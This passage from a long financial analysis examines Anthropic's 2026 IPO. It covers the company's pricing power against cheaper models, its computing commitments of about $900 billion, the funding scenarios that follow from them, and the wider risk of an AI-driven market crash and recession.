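An expert still has to find and fix the weak parts of a model's work, which may take a few minutes or most of a day, so a score of 82% does not mean that the model saves 82% of an employee's time. Models like this can be well worth paying for as assistants, but in their largest forecasts the optimists assume that much of the budget for wages will go to AI. Epoch is a small research organisation with unusually demanding work, so models may do better on routine office tasks.

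The gap between the two leading models is good for Anthropic, because a customer who tried both on work like Epoch's would have a reason to pay more for Claude. The models roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, so a customer who looked only at benchmarks would buy the cheaper one.

### Why useful AI can be cheap

How much a customer will pay for Claude depends on the next best option as well as the value of the work. Suppose a company uses AI to check contracts, and each check is worth $50 to it. Claude gets 95% of them right, while an open model gets 85% right and costs 20 cents per check. If each mistake costs $10 to fix, the open model's extra mistakes cost the company an average of $1 per check, so it will pay at most $1.20 per check for Claude.

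| Open model's success rate | Cost of a mistake | Most the company will pay for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $10 | $1.20 |
| 85% | $50 | $5.20 |
| 92% | $50 | $1.70 |

The company keeps nearly all of the $50 in every case. Anthropic can charge the most where mistakes are expensive, which fits its focus on programming and professional work. But in the last row, where the open model has improved by seven points and Claude has stayed the same, the highest price Anthropic can charge has fallen by two thirds.

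Cheaper models have been catching up quickly. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $13 today will cost $1 in a year, if the customer is satisfied with today's quality. Some costs have fallen even faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

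Anthropic has had to pass on some of these savings. In August 2025 it charged $75 per million tokens written by its best Opus model, compared with $20 for Opus 5.5. It estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without the cuts, and with the same amount of use, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

The prospectus also says that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. At that price, customers have to give it about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. So far, customers have increased their tasks by more than that, but Lorica's insurer could not.

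Anthropic's gross margin of 85% leaves a lot of room for prices to fall. A rival with similar costs could charge $40 for what Anthropic sells at $100 and still more than cover the cost of serving customers. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's figures when setting its prices, now that they are public. Both companies also have to pay for training new models, however, which would make a price war harder to sustain. Makers of open models don't necessarily have to recover training costs from the same customers.

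The best argument on the other side is that customers keep choosing new models over cheap old ones. Models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which could not have happened if customers were content with last year's quality. Each improvement lets companies give AI work it previously did too badly to be useful, and for a while only one or two sellers offer models that do it well. Anthropic can keep prices high as long as such tasks appear faster than open models become able to do the earlier ones. This has been true of programming for about two years, and nobody yet knows whether it will be true of accounting or contract review.

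### Figures that would settle it

Net revenue retention will fall from 900% even if the business does well, because customers can't increase their spending ninefold every year. Successful software companies often report 110% to 130%. If new customers add 10 points of the 23% yearly growth in the ten-year calculation, existing customers have to spend 13% more each year, which is retention of about 113%. Retention below 100% would mean that existing customers were spending less overall.

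Gross retention, which counts spending cuts and departures but not increases, would be more revealing. In the example of the ten customers, it is 60%, because four left and the one customer's extra $84 million doesn't count. If Anthropic's gross retention stayed above 90% through a year of budget reviews, it would be hard to argue that companies were only experimenting.

Spending by office workers who don't write code is probably the best single test of whether Claude's success in programming will spread. If their average spending rises from $75 a month to several hundred dollars while prices per token keep falling, they must be giving Claude much more of their work. If it is still around $75 at the end of 2027, Anthropic will need to get far more of its future growth from programmers than most of the optimistic forecasts assume.

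Gross margin will help show who keeps the gains. If use grows quickly but the margin drops from 85% to 50%, customers are probably getting plenty of value and keeping most of it because of competition. Griffin's worry about prices would then be right even if Claude is as useful as Anthropic says.

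## Can the computing bills be paid if growth slows?

Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending within weeks, but some of its computing contracts run until 2045. Anthropic's prospectus of November 2 listed $895.4 billion in future commitments, most of it for computing and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the next version, eight days later, raised the total to $900.9 billion.

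Ordering computing capacity in advance has worked in Anthropic's favour so far. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the company's sales grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered.

In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing, or 58% of revenue. If revenue fell by a third and computing costs stayed the same, they would take up 87% of revenue.

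### Who Anthropic has to pay

The table shows the largest cloud contracts, as described by Zinner and by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
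| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | A serious breach, or for any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year.

The SpaceX contracts are much less binding. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the payments at $1.25 billion a month. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could stop paying about $37 billion a year by the middle of 2027. SpaceX can also cancel, which would be a problem for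 Anthropic if computing capacity were still scarce.

Anthropic has also agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, to lease equipment for a project called Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that partners will provide the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Anthropic hopes this will be cheaper in the long run and make it less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

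If the $895.4 billion counts all of these contracts in full, about $370 billion is owed to other suppliers. Akamai seems to be one of them, with a contract for about $11.6 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that contract in Akamai's filings but no mention of Akamai in Anthropic's prospectus.

Estimates of how much Anthropic is firmly obliged to pay vary widely. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of the total, or about $441 billion, can't be cancelled. Scherer's figure was at least $582 billion.

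Subtracting the doubtful contracts from the total gives a higher estimate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is in agreements that either have usable termination rights or depend on conditions, such as the supplier raising money or finding a site. The remaining amount, about $682 billion, is ten times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter, though the payments are spread over many years.

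Anthropic might be able to rent spare computing capacity to others, if its contracts allow it. SpaceX already rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, a rival. But Anthropic would have the most capacity to spare when its own sales were weak, and other AI companies might be trying to rent out theirs at the same time.

### Where the $750 billion figure came from

The first version of the prospectus supports the $750 billion figure that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier. Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in it. Adding the $125.2 billion of equipment rent and up to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips, due for delivery between 2028 and 2031, gives about $750 billion.

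The $895.4 billion leaves out the TPU purchases, whose price is not fixed, so it is not just an update of the earlier sum. By November Anthropic estimated that such open-ended agreements would cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, bringing the total it expects to pay to more than $1 trillion.

Without the TPU chips, the October figures add up to about $600 billion, almost $300 billion less than the November total. The minimum payment to Google rose by about $7 billion between the two versions. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from contracts that the first version mentioned without giving an amount, since its table of commitments was blank.

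### What happens at different growth rates

According to the prospectus, Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. That averages about $116 billion a year after the first year. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of about $39 billion a year, so its yearly bill will roughly triple even if it signs no more contracts.

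Whether Anthropic can afford this depends on how much of its revenue is left for computing after other costs. Nolan reports a third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes staff share awards and the donation charge. (Bloomberg had reported 11% in October.) Computing cost 58% of revenue, so other costs were about 27%, which left about 73% for computing.

Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales in November brought in about $118 billion, for a total of about $250 billion.

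The table shows what would be left at the end of 2030 if other costs stayed at 27% of revenue. It leaves out tax, interest and new loans. The fast case uses the 47% yearly growth in Morningstar's main forecast, and the moderate case uses the 23% that would justify the IPO price in the ten-year calculation above.

| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue, October 2026 to end of 2030 | Available for computing | Committed payments | Savings left at the end of 2030 |
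|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | $765 billion | $558 billion | $448 billion | $361 billion |
| 23% | $474 billion | $346 billion | $448 billion | $149 billion |
| None | $288 billion | $210 billion | $448 billion | $13 billion |
| Falling 20% a year | $181 billion | $132 billion | $448 billion | None, after running out in spring 2030 |

Anthropic would therefore have just enough money to pay its bills until the end of 2030 even if its revenue never grew again. It would then owe about $448 billion over the following 15 years and have about $50 billion a year to spend on computing. If revenue fell by 20% a year, the money would run out in about three and a half years.

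These results are better than most critics' descriptions suggest, mainly because Anthropic has raised so much money. Mowshowitz made a similar point in October, before the IPO raised more. Anthropic was also not using up its savings then. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite the operating loss.

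Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $80 billion in October, already ahead of the fast case, which has about $75 billion for that quarter. But a company growing that quickly would need more computing than Anthropic has ordered, so the $361 billion is too high. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to sign more contracts.

The slow-growth cases leave out Anthropic's option to cancel the SpaceX contracts, which would save well over $60 billion by the end of 2029. They also don't account for spending on salaries and research, which would not automatically fall with sales, or for investors being much less willing to buy new shares in a company that had stopped growing.

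Paying the computing bills would also take much less growth than justifying the share price. In the no-growth case, Anthropic would survive until 2031 by spending everything it raised in the IPO on computing that its customers didn't need. Its shareholders would lose most of their money long before it missed a payment.

### What a glut of chips would do to prices

An invented example shows how far prices could fall in the kind of glut that Griffin compared with empty airline seats. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, lasts five years and is in use 80% of the time, or about 35,000 hours. The owner needs $1.44 an hour to break even, made up of $1.14 to recover the $40,000 and 30 cents for electricity and other running costs.

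If there are too few customers, though, the owner is better off renting out the chip than leaving it idle, at any price above 30 cents an hour. At 50 cents, the owner loses most of the $40,000 but still earns $7,000 more than by switching the chip off. Prices can fall almost 80% below the break-even price before anyone has a reason to take chips off the market, and the glut lasts until demand catches up or the chips wear out.

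Cheap chips would help an AI company that had not ordered in advance. For example, Anthropic could be stuck paying $1.50 an hour under contract while a new rival rented the same computing for 50 cents and undercut it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the prices in its published contracts, so it is hard to say how badly this would hurt the company.

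Chip rental prices have already fallen sharply once during the AI boom. Renting an Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI at the time, could cost about $8 an hour in 2023, and by 2025 many providers charged $2 to $3. Demand for AI grew quickly throughout, so prices can fall without a slump in demand if supply grows faster.

The evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of computing. Older Nvidia chips rent for high prices, as Musk mentioned, and computing bought at short notice costs more than it does under Anthropic's long contracts, when in a glut it would cost less.

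High rents for old chips are also evidence of how long chips stay useful, which affects how profitable the cloud companies look. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years books a cost of about $17 billion a year. If the chips are worth using for only three years, the true cost is about $33 billion a year. The companies disagree about how long their equipment will last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

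The strong demand for old chips in 2026 supports the longer estimates of chips' useful lives for now. But it is weak evidence of how long the chips companies are buying today will stay useful, because almost any working chip can be rented out during a shortage. Old chips need more electricity for the same work, so in a glut they would be the first to stop being worth running.

### The cost of ordering too little

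Anthropic's problem in 2026 was too little computing capacity. It turned to expensive short-term computing, which led to its third-quarter operating loss. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, and its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company rushed to find capacity after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork.

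According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little computing power and might be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it has about a 90% chance of beating, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected.

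Suppose Anthropic can order computing for $1 a unit in advance or $2 at short notice. If it orders 100 units and needs 150, it pays $50 more than if it had ordered all 150 in advance. If it orders 150 and needs only 100, it wastes $50. Both mistakes cost $50, but it will have ordered too little when sales are better than expected and too much when they are worse. A cautious company should therefore prefer to order too little, even if that often means paying the higher price.

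The third-quarter loss fits this policy and is evidence that Anthropic underestimated demand. That mistake is reassuring for shareholders as long as customers don't leave for lack of capacity. The contracts Anthropic has signed since are a much larger bet than any it had made when Amodei spoke, but the calculation above suggests he has roughly kept to his rule. Anthropic could meet its commitments until 2031 without any growth, and few people would put the chance of no growth over that period as high as 10%.

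The forecasts behind the rule could be wrong. Anthropic underestimated demand for 2026, and a company that has recently run short of capacity may be tempted to order too much. Airlines and telecoms companies did so at the end of long booms, partly for this reason.

### Suppliers that also own shares and lend money

Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and have promised it more money. In April, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon was investing $5 billion while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier seems to be funding its customer's purchases.

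The sums in the prospectus suggest that Amazon and Google are funding only a small part of Anthropic's purchases from them. Amazon invested $5 billion under the April agreement and promised up to $15 billion more, which together equal 18% of what Anthropic has to pay it. Google invested $10 billion in the spring and promised up to $20 billion more, which together equal 25% of its contract. Most of the money for these contracts has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

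The promised money may also be unavailable if Anthropic's sales slow, which is when it would need the money most. Google's $20 billion depends partly on targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can delay the payments if Anthropic misses them. Amazon will pay its $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity covered by the two companies' contracts.

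Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPU chips, has promised the most, up to $42 billion. It accepts notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of quarterly rent for chips, so Anthropic can't draw the $42 billion as cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent postponed for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

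Outside lenders have paid for some of Anthropic's chips too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a loan deal of about $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A separate company, set up only for this purpose, borrows the money, buys TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Forkast puts the total of such borrowing at $71 billion. The debt is meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic must still pay the rent. This rent probably overlaps with the $125.2 billion of equipment rent, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

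Broadcom has agreed to support the resale value of the chips behind about $30 billion of these loans. If Anthropic stopped paying rent during a glut, Broadcom could lose that income, hold notes that Anthropic might not repay, and have to compensate lenders for chips that had lost much of their value.

Anthropic could cause trouble for other companies even if it never missed a payment. If its growth stalled and it cancelled the SpaceX contracts, SpaceX would have to find new tenants for a very large number of chips, which would push down rents across the market. Lower rents would reduce the value of the chips that secure other companies' loans, so lenders would charge more or stop lending. The prospectus warns that some of Anthropic's suppliers need those loans to build what they have promised. Those suppliers would then cut their orders from chip makers.

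If Anthropic got into trouble, its biggest suppliers would be hurt in several ways at once. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of unfulfilled contracts at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum accounts for 19% of them. Amazon would have to expect less revenue from those contracts and write down its Anthropic shares.

Owning shares also gives suppliers a reason to wait for payment. Amazon might well give Anthropic two more years to pay rather than push it into bankruptcy, lose a huge customer and be left with worthless shares. Lenders without shares have less to gain from waiting. A slowdown could therefore lead to several years of renegotiated contracts and cancelled data centres without a major default.

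Outsiders would struggle to see such problems coming. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides had disclosed only four of them by name. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion.

### Can the largest technology companies absorb the losses?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. Fortune reported the same month that the four companies other than Oracle planned capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

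The usual reply to worries about these sums is that the builders have very profitable businesses in advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud services. The same four companies made a combined profit of more than $350 billion in their 2025 financial years. Microsoft could write off its whole contract with Anthropic and remain very profitable. By contrast, many of the telecoms companies that laid too much cable before 2000 had borrowed heavily and had little other income, so they went bankrupt when prices fell.

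But The Next Web also reported that the spending had made free cash flow negative at Alphabet and Meta, meaning that their operations brought in less cash than the companies spent on buildings and equipment. This can happen even when profits are high, because accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years but the builder has to pay for it much sooner.

For example, a company that takes in $100 billion from its operations and spends $120 billion on data centres needs another $20 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders. If the data centres last ten years, only $12 billion of the spending counts as a cost in the first full year, so the company can still report a large profit.

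Because Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow, part of the AI boom now depends on investors' willingness to supply new money. In late October, Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a record share offering to pay for AI. The negative cash flow is not a sign that either company is close to failing. Both could make it positive again by building less, although they can't easily get out of the leases they have already signed.

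The largest builders' profitable businesses are a good reason to think they would survive a slump, but a weaker reason to think AI share prices would hold up, because the builders would protect themselves by cutting spending. If four companies cut their combined spending of $740 billion a year by a third, their suppliers would lose almost $250 billion in yearly sales. Much of that loss would fall on Nvidia and other chip makers whose share prices are based on expected growth.

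Oracle is in a weaker position because its free cash flow was already negative in 2025 and it depends heavily on one customer. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists about $300 billion of computing contracts for Oracle, all with OpenAI. On the same list, OpenAI has committed $730 billion in total and Anthropic $672 billion.

That is nearly 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, compared with about 8 times for Anthropic at October's rate. OpenAI's revenue has also stalled, so it may be the first to cut back. It has not disclosed the cancellation terms of most of its contracts, so it is unclear whether its suppliers could resist cuts more easily than Anthropic's could. If OpenAI did cut back, Anthropic could rent computing more cheaply when it ran short, but the largest sellers would lose some of the income they were counting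 on to finish the data centres Anthropic has ordered.

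## Who would bear the losses if the warnings are right?

Griffin expects strong companies to survive an AI crash, as Amazon survived the internet crash. Their survival would not protect people who own shares in other AI companies, have lent them money or work for them. Matt Scherer, who wanted the SEC to block Anthropic's IPO, thinks ordinary people would bear much of the loss, and that a successful IPO would leave them with more of it.

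### Scherer's argument against a successful IPO

On November 9, Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, argued against the idea that a successful sale was the least bad outcome because a failed one might start a crash. His argument has four steps:

1. AI shares and bonds fell in October because investors were rightly losing confidence in Anthropic and the rest of the industry.
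2. A successful IPO might restore that confidence for a time and so prop up AI share prices.
3. It would not fix the industry's weaknesses, so the danger of a crash would remain.
4. In the meantime, Silicon Valley and Wall Street would have passed some of their risk to ordinary people.

The weaknesses he has in mind are at the AI developers, at Oracle and at the "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. An Australian neocloud called Firmus sought a $30 billion valuation in October on yearly revenue of $51 million, or almost 600 times sales, and its IPO fell apart. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt then implied a 60% chance that it would default within five years. (Such figures usually overstate the true chance, because sellers of the insurance want extra pay for taking the risk.)

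So far there is little sign of the second step. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, but the Nasdaq Composite fell on each of the first two days of trading. GMO's theory about the supply of shares predicts falls like these, whereas Scherer thought the IPO might support prices. Two weeks of prices is too little evidence to tell which of them is right.

The fourth step is partly right. The founders sold only about $2 billion of shares in the IPO, but other staff could sell about $31 billion on the first day. Landymore blames insiders' sales for the fall the next day but gives no figure for those sales. Staff and early investors will be able to pass on much more of their risk in 2027, as the lock-ups expire.

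The larger transfer of risk in November was from Anthropic's suppliers and lenders to its new shareholders. In the no-growth case above, Anthropic's money lasts until the end of 2030, but without the $92 billion from the IPO it would run out in the autumn of 2029. If growth stopped, the new shareholders' money would therefore pay Google, Amazon and others for more than a year of computing, and the shareholders would get little in return.

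### How much ordinary savers could lose

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is at most 225 million shares, which cost about $19 billion at the offer price of $83. Losing all of it would be terrible for some of the buyers, but it is only about 0.01% of American households' total wealth. Individuals who bought through the allocation also paid less than they would have on the exchange the next morning, and those who held on had gained 46% by December 3.

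Far more people have retirement savings, but only a tiny part of that money is in Anthropic. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole American stock market has about $150 in Anthropic if the fund weights the company by only the shares sold in the IPO. If the fund counted every existing share, the figure would still be less than $2,000.

The same saver has roughly $30,000 in the Magnificent Seven. If those companies' shares fell by half, the saver would lose $15,000, a hundred times what they would lose if Anthropic became worthless. Blocking the IPO would not have removed this risk, because savers already owned those shares. Scherer's best reply is that an earlier crash would have been smaller. That is plausible if a crash was coming anyway, but much less persuasive if AI companies might still earn the profits investors expect.

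How much a fall in share prices hurts someone also depends on their age and type of pension. A 30-year-old who buys shares every month gains from a few years of low prices, but someone about to retire may have to sell at those prices. In a traditional pension that promises a fixed income, the employer (or the taxpayer, for public workers) has to make up most of any shortfall.

Pension savers can lose money on AI without owning any AI shares. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) write that pension funds and insurers have bought more hard-to-sell assets, including private loans in some cases. These investors also rely increasingly on the same fund managers, so many may try to sell at once.

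The rich would bear most of the direct losses from a fall in share prices. The wealthiest tenth of American households own almost nine tenths of the shares and share funds that households hold outside pensions. Most other people have more to fear from losing their jobs in a recession.

### Gensler's forecast of a recession

Gary Gensler, the former SEC chairman, made such a forecast in a CNN interview on November 16, when he said of AI, "It's already a bubble." He explained that financial markets pay for new infrastructure "in anticipation of revenues, but the revenues come later" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*). His examples of booms that ended badly were the railways, electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, according to *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (The Express Tribune,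 2026).

Former SEC chair Gary Gensler thinks this boom has been too large and too fast, with big technology companies spending five times as much in 2026 as three years earlier. Коммерсантъ's *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026) reports that he expects the neoclouds to suffer first. He also worries about their lenders. In 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026), he argues that lenders have lent too much too quickly, and that circular deals and off-balance-sheet debts hide how much they could lose. He thinks the technology giants will probably survive. He expects a recession similar to the one after the dot-com crash and milder than the one after 2008.

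Gensler's forecast is more testable than Griffin's because it has a rough date. He told CNN that the downturn would start before the presidential election in November 2028. Within days he said on a podcast to expect "some breakage" in "the next 18 to 30 months", according to *Agents of Tech* in his newsletter, Power and Consequences (2026). Taken literally, that is May 2028 to May 2029, so his two forecasts overlap only in the six months or so before the election.

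Investment booms end, but a recession doesn't always follow a crash. In October 1987 American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, and the economy kept growing. Jared Bernstein said in an interview with Connecticut Public (2025) that there was "no question it could trigger a recession" if an AI bubble burst.

Gensler was also a little unfair to Anthropic when he said that "they don't have the cash flows yet" (quoted in Power and Consequences, 2026, *Newsmax National Report and Bloomberg The Close*). Anthropic's operations already bring in more cash than they use, though he is right that the company will need much more to pay for its computing contracts.

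Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, thinks the autumn's falls may be only a correction. According to 财联社, he calls the market a "self-correcting bubble", in which worries about high prices keep those prices from rising too far. He points out that chip makers' shares are cheaper relative to their profits than the average share. As with Nvidia, this is reassuring only if the profits last.

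### Why 2008 did more damage than the dot-com crash

| | 2000 to 2002 | 2007 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in large American companies' shares | 49% | 57% |
| Wealth lost | About $8 trillion of shares | About $11 trillion of household wealth, including homes |
| Fall in American output | Less than 1% | About 4% |
| Highest unemployment rate during or after | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Jobs lost | About 2.7 million | About 8.7 million |

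Share prices fell by similar proportions in the two crashes, but output fell several times as much after 2007, mainly because of debt.

Most of the losses in the dot-com crash fell on shareholders. *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026) recounts that Global Crossing, which laid fibre-optic cable across 27 countries, told investors in 2001 that its network was "fully funded" and went bankrupt 221 days later. Its founder had already sold about $700 million of stock, but the remaining shareholders got nothing. Global Crossing and other telecoms companies also never repaid billions of dollars they owed, but many investors shared those losses and the large banks survived them.

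In 2007 the losses were on mortgages, many of them held by banks that had little money of their own to absorb losses. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded with $10 from its owners and $90 it borrowed. If it loses $5 on the loans, it has $5 of its own money behind the remaining $95. To get back to $1 of its own money for every $10 of loans, it has to raise new money or shrink its lending to $50. A $5 loss can therefore reduce lending by $45, including lending to businesses that had nothing to do with the bad loans.

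If an investor who hasn't borrowed loses $5 on $100 of shares, they have $95 left, and nobody else has to sell anything or go without a loan. After 2007, millions of households also owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth, and they cut their spending for years.

### Which features are present now

Share prices look more like those of 2000. The Federal Reserve's stability report of November 13 found that shares were expensive relative to profits by historical standards, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. It also found that the extra return investors could expect from shares over safe bonds was close to the bottom of its historical range, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). One measure had improved because profit forecasts had risen faster than prices, but the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that current valuations depend on "very ambitious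 earnings expectations" for AI companies.

Household finances are much stronger than in 2007. The Fed found that household debt was below its historical median relative to the size of the economy, and that most homeowners had substantial equity in their homes. Banks had close to record levels of capital. These are the best reasons to think that an AI crash would not be like the crash of 2008.

But borrowing for AI has grown quickly. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6%. The Fed thinks investment in data centres may soon grow faster than telecoms investment did in the 1990s.

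Some of the risk is hard to see, as it was before 2008. Seven large technology companies have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that they have also made about $3 trillion of AI commitments that don't appear as debt, including leases and guarantees. (Bloomberg's count of future spending probably includes much of this too, so the two totals should not be added together.) A company that guarantees another's loan has to pay only if the borrower fails to, which is likely to happen when the guarantor's own business is also doing badly.

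The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data centre developers, private lending funds and others involved in financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This includes loans to some of the safest companies in the world. If a quarter of the total went bad and the banks recovered half of that, they would lose about $125 billion. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed assumed losses of more than $550 billion at 22 large banks, and all of them stayed above the minimum capital requirements. But an AI crash would bring other losses at the same time, such as unpaid loans to people who had lost their jobs.

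The IMF is less confident about banks worldwide. In its stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test models a severe global downturn, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an AI crash. According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, the IMF's October report also found that a fall in AI shares would not necessarily threaten the financial system, but could if borrowing and concentrated holdings made it worse.

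Vamvakidis and Wu describe one way losses could spread. The IMF examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of loans and promised $1.4 trillion of purchases in return. The funding equals about 68% of the promised purchases, compared with 18% in Anthropic's deal with Amazon and 25% in its deal with Google. If a company funded this way got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, its investors' stakes would lose value, and its lenders would have weaker security for their loans.

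Hedge funds have also borrowed more than at any time since the Fed's data began in 2013. They use the money for many kinds of trades, so only part of it is a bet on AI, but a fund that has to repay its lenders may sell whatever it can. The market professionals the Fed surveyed mentioned AI more often than any other risk, but they thought cyberattacks and government debt could do the worst damage.

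Even a crash without a banking crisis could hurt more than the one in 2000, because American shares are now worth about twice the country's yearly output, compared with about 1.6 times then. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a fall as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and take about 2 percentage points off economic growth. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021) found that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $20 trillion loss would therefore reduce spending by about $600 billion a year, or 2% of output, which is in line with Gopinath's estimate.

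AI companies would also build less. If the four largest builders cut their spending by a third, as in the example above, the direct loss would be at most 0.8% of American output, and less in practice because they import many of the chips and build some of the data centres abroad.

In 2001 the Fed reduced the damage from the dot-com crash by cutting its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year, and rising house prices made up for some of the wealth that people had lost on shares. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt and renewed inflation leave governments much less room to support the economy if shares crash again. They recommend limiting borrowing in the AI sector beforehand, partly by making banks hold more capital against their loans to it.
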